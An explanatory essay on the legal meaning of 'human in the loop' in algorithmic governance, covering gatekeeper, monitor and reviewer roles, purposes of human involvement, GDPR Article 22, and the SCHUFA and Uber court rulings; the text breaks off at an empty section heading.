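# Humans in the Loop in Law: Gatekeepers, Monitors and Decision-Makers in Algorithmic Governance

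## What a human in the loop is

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution an automated process needs before its decision can take effect. The phrase comes from engineering. Lawmakers and legal scholars now use it for the officials, doctors, judges and recruiters who work with algorithms that score, sort or recommend, and many laws address the risks of such algorithms by requiring a person somewhere in the process. The survey *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Those policies require quite different things of the person, so two lawyers can use "human in the loop" to mean people with different roles.

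### One decision, from data to letter

In an imaginary benefits agency, a computer system compares claims every night with tax records and earlier claims. It flags some as possibly fraudulent and proposes suspending payment on each of them. In the morning, a caseworker sees the flags for her district. A supervisor, who handles no individual claims, watches how many claims the system flags and where, and can switch it off. If the agency suspends a payment, the claimant gets a letter and can object.

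The decision loop is the sequence from the claimant's data, through the system's output, to a decision that takes effect on the claimant. An output is whatever the system produces: a score, a flag, a ranking, a recommendation or a finished decision. In the agency, the flag alone doesn't affect the claimant, but the suspension does. To override an output is to disregard, change or reverse it, as the caseworker does when she keeps a flagged payment going. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also defines two roles. The provider (here, a software company) develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer (here, the agency) uses it under its own authority.

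"Loop" is, strictly, the wrong word for this. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image to early drawings of remotely supervised machines, in which sensor readings travel to a controller and instructions travel back, forming a circle. A benefits decision has no such return path. Data arrives from many places, the suspension goes out to the claimant, and nothing routinely flows back to the tax office. Wilson and colleagues also point to a weaker everyday sense, in which someone kept "in the loop" receives information and normally does nothing about it. An agency could copy its caseworkers in on every suspension and truthfully call them "in the loop" while giving them no say. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean using such language to put a system in the best light.

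### In, on and out of the loop

The engineering field behind the phrase is supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer steers the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lineages that have since merged. In aviation the human's role is to prevent harm, in the weapons debate it is to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning it is to supply feedback that improves the model. The machine-learning usage causes much of the confusion between disciplines, because computer scientists would call someone who labels training images a human in the loop, even though that person takes no part in decisions about particular claimants.

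Lawyers took the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The report also treated a weapon as effectively out of the loop when a person is nominally on the loop but supervises very little, a caveat that still applies.

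At the agency, the caseworker who must approve every suspension is in the loop, and the supervisor is on it. If a flag suspended payments without anyone approving or watching, humans would be out of the loop, or "off" it, as American lawyers tend to say.

### The definition that fits the statutes, and its trouble

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The definition covers the doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool and the commander who declines a recommended target. It also includes people whom others would describe as "on the loop", provided they can intervene in an individual decision. It excludes a hiring system that rejects applicants with no human review. The human does not have to be effective, so a caseworker who approves every flag without reading it still qualifies. Crootof and colleagues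 deliberately left out effectiveness because they wanted to catalogue laws that put people into decisions without making sure those people can do the job.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, set a stricter test, counting a human as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases. They also distinguish being in the loop from appearing to be. If the agency's system sent out suspension letters by itself, over a caseworker's printed signature, the claimant would think a human was involved when none was. The paper calls this mismatch "skeuomorphic humanity".

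Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading, chiefly because it leaves out most of the people who matter. Somebody chose which records the agency's system compares, somebody set the score above which it flags a claim, and a manager decided how many flags a caseworker must clear in a day. None of them is involved in a single, particular decision, but any of them may affect the claimant more than the caseworker does. The law and technology scholar Meg Leta Jones had already made the point, writing that "humans will always be in the loop".

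Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how one defines the task. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator that no longer has an operator. If its task is to move up and down on request, no human is in the loop. If the task includes choosing a floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, the agency's caseworker is in the loop if the task is suspending payments, but no human is if the task is picking which claims deserve suspicion, because the system does that alone every night. A legislator who demands "a human in the decision" therefore needs to specify which decision she means.

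A regulator who sees only the caseworker will regulate only the caseworker, who can do no more than her skills, her time and the system's screens allow. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and to state which of nine possible purposes the human serves. This seems right as advice to regulators, but the wider view is harder to use as a definition. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that once the loop includes every programmer and designer, it becomes hard to draw any useful line.

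### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper distinction, based on the person's causal role rather than where she stands in the process. A person is in the loop if the process could not have produced an effective decision without her, which makes her involvement constitutive. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, modify or override them, which makes her involvement corrective. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

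The simplest way to apply the test is to imagine that the caseworker is ill and no one covers for her. If the system cannot suspend a payment until she clicks "approve", the flags pile up and the payments continue. If the system instead suspends each flagged payment after 48 hours unless she objects, every flagged claimant loses the money, including those she would have cleared at a glance. Her failure to respond has a different effect under each arrangement, even though her screen might look almost identical under both, with the same flag, the same file and one button.

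Both arrangements appear on the engineering scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves"; at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. On the scale, the move from level 5 to level 6 is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the human's role in kind. For legal purposes they have a good case, because from level 6 up, decisions can take effect on people without any human having looked at them.

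But a gate holds back whatever the system proposes, so it does not always protect people. If the agency had built its system to propose payments instead of suspensions, the caseworker's illness would leave claimants without money.

A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. Suppose a caseworker approves two hundred flags in a morning and has not refused one in a year. The system produces the flags without her, but none takes effect until she approves it, so causally the system does not decide alone. Baum and Laux include the word "effectively" in their definition to capture this dependence on her approval.

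By contrast, a supervisor who watches all morning and does nothing does not cause any of the suspensions, since they would all have happened anyway. His supervision still has value, because he would have stopped the system if it had begun to flag a whole neighbourhood. When he does step in, he becomes causally necessary for that outcome, so he can look much like a gatekeeper from the outside.

The causal test only partly avoids the elevator problem, because someone still has to decide where the process being tested begins and ends. Baum and Laux accept this and give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver holds several positions at once. Likewise, the agency's caseworker is a gate for suspensions but has no position in the flagging.

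A benefits system can also use different arrangements for different claims. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a welfare system that should hand a claim to an official when income records conflict. Only those claims would then require an official's involvement. The EDPS warns against assuming that the handover will happen, since systems are often poor at detecting cases they cannot handle.

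Baum and Laux's terms are recent, but other researchers have begun to use them. Baum and Laux further divide corrective roles by timing, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, follows this division in classifying its setting as corrective involvement with a delay.

### Four positions in the agency

Most legal rules about humans and algorithms have one of four positions in mind.

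| Position | Who holds it in the agency | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The caseworker, when she must approve each proposed suspension | The payment continues |
| Decision-maker | The caseworker, when she decides the case herself with the flag as one item in the file | The payment continues |
| Monitor | The supervisor, who watches the running system and may intervene | Suspensions take effect as usual |
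| Reviewer on request | A colleague who re-examines an automated suspension after the claimant objects | The suspension stands |

The gatekeeper and the decision-maker occupy the same causal position, so the test cannot distinguish them. They differ in who forms the decision. The gatekeeper receives a finished proposal and approves or rejects it. The decision-maker has to reach her own result, which might be to ask the claimant for a payslip. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a risk score and must still decide on parole. In a busy office, a decision-maker can become a gatekeeper without any change in the rules if she starts from the flag, looks for reasons to depart from it, and finds none.

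Like the monitor, the reviewer on request corrects decisions that otherwise stand, but only when the claimant asks for a review. A claimant who doesn't open the letter therefore gets no review. If an objection delays the suspension, the review can prevent the loss; otherwise it can only restore money the claimant has already gone without.

### What the position leaves open

Two caseworkers in the same gatekeeping role could handle the same claim differently. One might open the file and see that the "undeclared income" was a tax refund, while the other just clicks "approve". Their causal positions are identical, but only the first has exercised judgement. The second is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. People who do this are not necessarily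 lazy. The EDPS describes operators who defer to a system because they feel unqualified to question the complex data it handles, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under that kind of influence.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgement alongside the system from one who forms it through the system. A caseworker who has read the system's flags for ten years may have learned from them what to find suspicious. Even if she reads every file and judges it sincerely, she is then no longer much of an independent check.

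The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Human involvement is meaningful if it is substantial enough to take a decision out of that category. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Under the same guidelines, the person should have the competence and authority to change the decision. Competence means the knowledge, skill, information and time to judge an output. Authority means the power to act on that judgement, in practice as well as on paper. A caseworker whose manager questions every refusal, for example, has that power only on paper.

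Human oversight, the central term of the AI Act, is the duty to make a system controllable by people and to assign people to control it. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer must be prepared and positioned to watch a system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially, which makes oversight inherently corrective. They conclude, as many lawyers may find odd, that a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system can protect claimants better than a caseworker whose approval is required but who gives it without reading the case. That is plausible, but the Act uses the term more broadly than they do. Its article on human oversight also covers gatekeeping, since for some uses of biometric identification it forbids anyone to act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

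## Why the law wants a human involved

The EU and Colorado both require human involvement before anyone acts on a facial recognition match. Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted people to correct a bias, since the technology makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men. A legislature could also require a person to explain a decision, slow it down or take the blame for it, and someone suited to one of these jobs may be no use for another. Lawmakers rarely say which purpose they have in mind, so Crootof and colleagues drew up a list of nine.

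### Nine purposes

| Purpose | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: improve the result | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because her patient is a Jehovah's Witness | Expertise, facts about the case, power to change the result |
| Resilience: limit the damage when the system fails | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Emergency training and controls that respond at once |
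| Justificatory: give reasons | An official explains a refusal of parole to the prisoner | Insight into how the system reached its output |
| Dignitary: show respect for the person affected | A judge passes sentence, even if an algorithm would predict reoffending better | Time and attention for that person |
| Accountability: answer for the outcome | A doctor who uses diagnostic software stays responsible for the diagnosis | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
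| Stand-in: signal that someone has dealt with the risk | An agency adds a sign-off to reassure critics | Nothing beyond being there |
| Friction: slow the process | A trader must approve each high-frequency trade | Power to delay |
| Warm body: keep a job | A driver stays in a self-driving truck because a union insisted | An employment contract |
| Interface: connect the system to its users | A tax adviser enters a client's answers and translates the software's jargon | Skill with people and with the software |

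One person often serves several of these purposes at once, but the purposes have very different requirements. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas someone who justifies a decision needs to understand it but not to change it. A person who is there only to absorb blame needs no powers. If the benefits agency wants to give claimants a day's grace before a suspension, a junior clerk who knows nothing about fraud can release each suspension the next morning. To catch wrong flags, the agency needs someone who knows enough about fraud to recognize them and has the power to stop the suspension.

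Correction covers more than factual mistakes. The doctor in the table adjusts an estimate that is right for most patients but not for the one she is treating. A person may also correct a result that is statistically accurate but reproduces a social bias.

Michigan's unemployment agency tried to detect fraud without a person to correct its system's errors. The system, MiDAS, flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of the system's fraud findings wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The reviewers may have helped, or they may have had easier cases, but 44% is a poor result for people meant to correct errors. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

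People also disguise one purpose as another. Professions tend to defend their place in the loop by pointing to errors that only they can catch, and sometimes they are right. But if the worry is errors, a regulator could demand a better algorithm instead, though that might eliminate jobs. Crootof and colleagues don't object to protecting jobs, but they want lawmakers to state that aim openly, because keeping a doctor in the loop is a questionable gain if she injures more patients.

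### The MABA-MABA trap

Many legal requirements for human involvement seem to start from a comparison of what humans and machines do well. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts made such a comparison for air traffic control, listing machines as better at routine, repetitive work and humans as better at improvising. Lists like his later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". On a modern list, algorithms would have the advantage in speed, consistency and the amount of information they can weigh, and humans in understanding context, making moral judgements and handling unfamiliar cases. Adding a human to an algorithmic system can therefore seem to combine all of these strengths.

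Crootof and colleagues accept much of the list but reject the conclusion, because adding a machine changes the human's work. A caseworker who used to investigate claims now checks flags. She has to stay alert through hundreds of similar cases, which people do badly, and over the years she may lose the investigative skill that justified putting her there. When she departs from the system's advice, she may do so in biased ways. Crootof and colleagues also take up a problem that Green (2021) raises in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The agency bought the system because it was supposed to outperform caseworkers, but it now relies on caseworkers to notice the system's errors.

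When a human and a machine work together, their weaknesses can combine as easily as their strengths. The human's slowness can cancel the machine's speed, and her prejudice can undo its consistency, while the machine's pace can leave her no time to consider the context she was meant to supply. Some failures come from the connection between the two. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain was running it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. Listing what sailors and computers each do well would not have predicted this failure.

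Combining humans and machines can work. For a time, teams of humans and computers played better chess than either did alone, and American regulators of railways, nuclear plants and medical devices write rules for the human and the machine together. But Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of the two did significantly worse than the better one alone.

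### Respect for the person affected

The case for requiring a human could rest on dignity, even if the human may not improve the result. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, writing about the EU's data protection rules before the GDPR, feared that people's "data shadows" would replace the people themselves. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the dignity argument. In the strong form, a machine's decision treats a person as an object, and a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weak form, the human matters because of what she does, such as considering circumstances missing from the data or listening to an objection.

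The caseworker who approves two hundred flags in a morning is a problem for the strong form. A human made every one of those decisions, yet it is hard to see how approving a file without opening it shows the claimant any respect. A defender could reply that respect requires attention as well as a human, but then the attention is what matters, and the strong form has become the weak one. The example doesn't refute the weak form, but anyone who relies on it must specify what the human does for the claimant and admit that a human who approves files unread does not do it.

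Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a better version of the strong form, based on equality. They argue that whoever judges should be someone who could in turn be judged, regardless of how this affects the results. A machine can't meet this condition, however accurate it becomes. The idea fits a jury or a sentencing judge well, but it fits an office that clears fraud flags less well because the caseworker there hardly judges anyone.

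### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether anything justifies a general right to have a human decide. Humans design algorithmic systems and largely produce the data that trains them, so a right to some human involvement would always be satisfied. Huq therefore argues that the right has to mean human judgement after the machine has classified someone. He also limits the question to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data, such as welfare claims and bail, so most trials fall outside it.

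Huq does not think accuracy supports the right to a human decision. He reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can perform, so a right to accuracy would favour the machine in those cases. He takes seriously the possibility that errors fall more heavily on one race, but argues that returning the decision to humans who make more errors would not fix this.

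Huq is wary of the word "dignity", which American Supreme Court justices have used in five senses, according to a survey he cites. He also questions the factual assumption behind the argument. A claimant might prefer a machine to a hurried official, a powerful stranger who examines her failings, perhaps in public, and may simply dislike her. Huq does not think that a defendant lost in criminal procedure understands much more than one who receives an unexplained score. Some theorists hold that a state's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens taking part in decisions about them, and Huq concedes in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to them.

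The most difficult case for Huq is Catherine Taylor's. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that human review helped Taylor, but asks what a right to review would do across all cases. Reviewers catch some of the machine's errors but add their own, and the total may go up. He borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off.

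His example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court stopped treating them as binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion makes sentencing less consistent, but weaker evidence that it leads to more errors, because some judges may have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines. The growth in racial disparities makes that explanation harder to accept.

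Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one, which would let people challenge the system as a whole. He develops the idea in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a short Psyche essay prompted partly by the predicted exam grades of 2020. Wealthier families are better placed to appeal against a grade, so individual appeals would tend to correct their children's grades and leave errors in other children's grades uncorrected. Some appeals would also succeed when the original grade was right. He therefore prefers compulsory audits to individual lawsuits. He also reports that roughly 85% of 40,195 fraud flags in Michigan were false, a little below the audit figure, and remarks that the 44% error rate for cases with human involvement is not much better than flipping a coin.

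Huq's argument about who appeals is persuasive, but an audit would not have helped Catherine Taylor. A well-calibrated system still makes mistakes about particular people, and an auditor who finds the overall error rate acceptable has no reason to open Taylor's file. The law could require agencies to conduct audits and also offer reviews. Huq's argument is stronger against a general right to review than against review where records are known to be bad.

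### Apparent humans and empty procedures

The argument so far is based on the assumption that people know whether a human made a decision, but they don't always know. For example, a claimant may get an automated letter with a caseworker's signature on it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "faux automation" for the reverse case, where a system looks automated but a human is controlling it, such as a robot that seems to drive itself while a remote operator steers it.

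Either mismatch can harm the person affected. A claimant who believes that a caseworker weighed her circumstances may write in to plead hardship when she should demand a check of the tax records. One who believes that a computer decided may never look for the official she could have persuaded. The public also can't settle whether to accept automated benefits decisions without knowing which decisions are automated. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect such mismatches to persist because agencies have an incentive to make their systems look human-run, and developers have an incentive to market systems as automatic before they are.

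The law sometimes protects appearances for their own sake. An American judge must step aside if she even seems partial, because public faith in the courts would otherwise suffer. But the judge must also be impartial in fact, so this rule does little to justify an agency's use of a caseworker who has no real influence on its decisions.

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, explains why lawmakers may settle for the appearance of human oversight. Oversight is easy to add to a procedure, and anyone can see whether a person is present. Koulu warns that it could become "an empty procedural shell" that officials cite to justify automation but that does nothing to protect fundamental rights.

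Koulu names two things that human decision-makers bring to law. The first is discretion, which lets an official apply a general rule sensibly to an odd case and prevents gross injustice. The second is encounter, the experience of being heard by another person. Even the slowness of legal procedure may be useful, because it gives the decision-maker time to think. If the agency's caseworker is not allowed to consider hardship, never meets a claimant and has twenty seconds for each file, she is still a gatekeeper because the law requires her click, but she provides none of what Koulu is trying to preserve.

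In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green goes further and argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for the harm. The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would do without the policy. Adding a caseworker makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have rejected the system, but even a weak check may be an improvement if the agency would have run it with nobody watching.

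### Whether a human makes decisions seem fairer

Even a token human might be worth having if her presence led people to accept decisions, and there is some evidence that it does. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it.

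In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied decision-making that combines humans and machines. They based their scenario on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes about what they value in a decision-maker. They then ran a preregistered online study with 223 participants, who read about a city using either a fully automated process or one that combined a human with an AI system. The descriptions also varied in whether the system followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and in whether its data was public. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process.

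Participants thought a human and machine together were more able and more benevolent than the machine alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought the pair had more integrity. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own on perceived integrity. People who thought the decision-maker had ability and integrity also tended to see the process as fair. The statistical analysis suggests that involving a human made the process seem fairer because it made the decision-maker seem to have more of both qualities.

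Earlier research is less encouraging. Most of it compared humans with machines, and people usually preferred the humans. Yurrita and colleagues discuss three studies that compared full automation with a combination of human and machine. Two found no significant difference, one with a human supervising every decision and the other with a human handling only the cases in which the system had low confidence. The third found that the combination had a benefit for simple tasks. For complex tasks, participants preferred the combination only when they could compare it side by side with a human deciding alone.

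The people in the Amsterdam scenario had only read about a human and could not know whether she would open the files, so they were rating a promise of human involvement. An agency could get the same ratings with a caseworker who approves every case without opening the file, at least until claimants found out. Perceived fairness is therefore a risky reason to require a human, and an agency that relies on it has little incentive to check what the human does.

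### The case for keeping humans out

Lobel regards much of the preference for humans as a bias that the law should help people overcome. In some experiments, patients have given up better health care to have a human decide. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, even if the machine performs better there. She proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever it outperforms people. Under her proposal, the law would forbid human intervention in some circumstances. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that did so when they surveyed the field in 2023.

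Lobel's main complaint is that critics apply a double standard, listing an algorithm's failures without asking how often humans fail at the same task. She wants regulators to compare humans and algorithms on current performance, reach, opacity, the ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to people who favor algorithms.

Her examples vary in strength. The best may be the automatic clearing of criminal records for people already legally entitled to it. The legislature has settled who qualifies, and requiring those people to apply mostly burdens them. She also cites an official American figure that attributes 94% of serious crashes to human error, but it doesn't measure how many crashes automated vehicles would cause if they replaced human drivers. She supports the Californian governor's 2023 veto of a bill that would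 have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. The bill's backers had presented it as both a safety measure and protection for 60,000 truckers' jobs, mixing the corrective and warm-body purposes that Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to separate.

Lobel's aviation example is weaker than she suggests. She cites a rule that lets planes fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if, among other conditions, they are on autopilot, and she treats it as an established rule for keeping humans out of the loop. But the pilots are still in the cockpit, where they can monitor the autopilot and take over if it fails. The rule therefore puts them on the loop rather than out of it, and they keep their resilience role.

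Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that because humans decide badly, machines will do better. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. Algorithms also tend to favour what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. If the agency's system measures only income and past claims, "does this person need help?" becomes "does this record look like earlier frauds?", and answering the second question accurately does not show that the machine is better at answering the first. Solove and Matsumi also note that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Their objection therefore supports having people make some decisions from the start, but gives little support to adding a reviewer at the end.

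A more practical difficulty with a duty to automate is that someone has to establish that the machine is better. While MiDAS was generating false fraud accusations against thousands of people in Michigan, the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million, because state law imposed heavy penalties. An agency in that position would be a poor judge of whether its system had outperformed its staff.

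## How much human involvement makes a decision legally human

A legislature that wants a person involved in decisions must also decide how much that person has to do. Data protection laws mostly address this indirectly, by adding protections for decisions that a machine makes alone or almost alone. If the benefits agency's system suspends payments by itself, the agency needs a specific legal ground for automating, and must tell claimants about the system and build in safeguards. The agency therefore benefits from having a caseworker click to approve each suspension first, because it can then argue that a human decided and that these requirements don't apply.

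If a nominal human reviewer takes a decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the regulation's general principles still apply. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation can read the category of solely automated decisions narrowly and then tell people nothing about its system. Claimants who don't know the system exists can hardly complain that its human reviewer does nothing, and regulators will struggle to find out.

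### Article 22, element by element

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has serious enough effects. European regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat this right as a prohibition, so an agency must comply even if no claimant objects. The prohibition applies when three conditions are met.

There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the flag, the caseworker's click and the letter are all candidates.

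The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she is likely to commit fraud. A decision can also be automated without profiling, as in the 2018 EU guidelines' example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence.

The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit qualifies, since the guidelines give the denial of a social benefit, such as child or housing benefit, as an example of a legal effect. Refusing someone credit or a job can be similarly significant, but choosing which advertisement she sees usually isn't.

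Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants and would find it hard to show that people who depend on its money consented freely, so it would normally need a law authorising such decisions. If a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand that a human review it.

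Most disputes about human involvement concern the word "solely". Under a literal reading, almost any human contribution would take a decision outside the article, even a clerk printing the letter. Nobody defends this reading, but the article's text contains no alternative.

### More than a token gesture

The 2018 guidelines fill the gap by asking for meaningful oversight instead of a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision should have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The decision remains solely automated if she routinely applies the system's results without any actual influence on them, but not if the system only makes a recommendation and she considers other factors before deciding. Levitina notes that the same standard applies to someone who reviews a decision later. The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their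 data protection impact assessments how much humans are involved and at what stage. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how data protection authorities are likely to read the article.

"Actual influence" is difficult to judge from outside. A caseworker who agrees with every flag may be rubber-stamping, or the flags may be right. Her agreement rate alone doesn't show which, though a year without one refusal should prompt a regulator to investigate. It would help to know whether she opens the files, how long she spends on them and what happened the last time she disagreed.

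It is also unclear whether a person who can only approve or refuse has enough influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how far a human can change what the machine computes, using route-planning software as an example. A driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route performs "trivial monitoring", because the software would compute the same route whoever was in the car. A driver who picks one of several routes performs an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", the driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the software asks questions and may recommend the train instead. The paper favours this last arrangement as potentially the most reliable, and criticises Article 22 for not accounting for such differences.

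On this classification, a caseworker who can only approve or refuse is a trivial monitor, however carefully she reads. That may be useful to someone designing the system, but it is a poor reading of the law. If she refuses to suspend a claimant's payments, the payments continue. The machine's output is the same, but the decision about the claimant has changed, and Article 22 protects the claimant from having that decision left to a machine. The more serious problem is that the power to refuse doesn't help if the caseworker never has a reason to use it.

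Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to presume that the process is automated and add effective oversight. Its example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS describes its advice as practical and disclaims any legal interpretation. The advice is sensible because the deployer holds the records that could show whether its staff ever disagree with the system.

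### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on whether producing a credit score can itself count as a decision when another business uses the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whose loan application had failed after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the figure. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, she challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice as C-634/21.

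The obvious way to apply Article 22 would have been to ask whether a bank employee had considered the application. The refusal would have been solely automated only if nobody had, and the bank would then have been responsible for it. Either way, SCHUFA's score would only have been preparation for the bank's decision.

The Court rejected this division. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It took the other facts from the German court, which had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is too low. The score, calculated without human involvement, therefore significantly affected the applicant even if a human refused the loan.

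Without this ruling, the bank and SCHUFA could have divided the work so that neither owed the applicant an explanation of the score that led to her refusal. The bank might have had to explain an automated refusal, but it couldn't explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain because it only supplied information.

The judgment also makes a nominal human decision-maker a weaker defence. Even if the bank employee had all the competence and authority that the guidelines call for, the score would still count as a decision if she followed it in almost all cases. The Court did not have to decide whether her involvement was meaningful, because it treated the score, produced before she became involved, as the legal decision.

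The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". "Almost all cases" was enough, but a bank that follows the score in 70% of its refusals and asks for more documents in the rest would be harder to classify. It is also uncertain whether the reasoning covers an organisation that produces and uses its own scores. SCHUFA sold its scores to others, and the gap the Court wanted to close arose because one company produced the score and another used it. The benefits agency runs its own system, so a claimant can at least put her questions to the body that has the answers. Still, the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on there being two companies, and it would be odd if the agency could avoid the ruling by moving the software in-house.

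### What Uber could not prove

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. The drivers said software had fired them. Uber answered that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team in Kraków then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

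On paper, this is more human involvement than the benefits agency offers, with two reviewers instead of one. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before Uber closed their accounts. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as solely automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the logic behind them.

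The other cases concerned access to data, and there too the court looked at more than the termination of drivers' contracts. It ordered Ola to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers, and it required Uber to disclose more about how it automatically allocated work and set fares. No human reviewed most of these decisions, which are individually small but together determine how much drivers earn.

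The account-closure ruling matters mostly for its treatment of evidence. Uber described a procedure, but the court wanted facts about the people who carried it out. This fits the presumption that the EDPS recommends and is practical, since a driver in London can't know what a reviewer in Kraków read before clicking. However, because Uber lost for lack of proof, the ruling doesn't establish how much its reviewers would have had to do for the decisions to count as human, and another company with the same reviewers and better records might have won.

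### Processes with several stages

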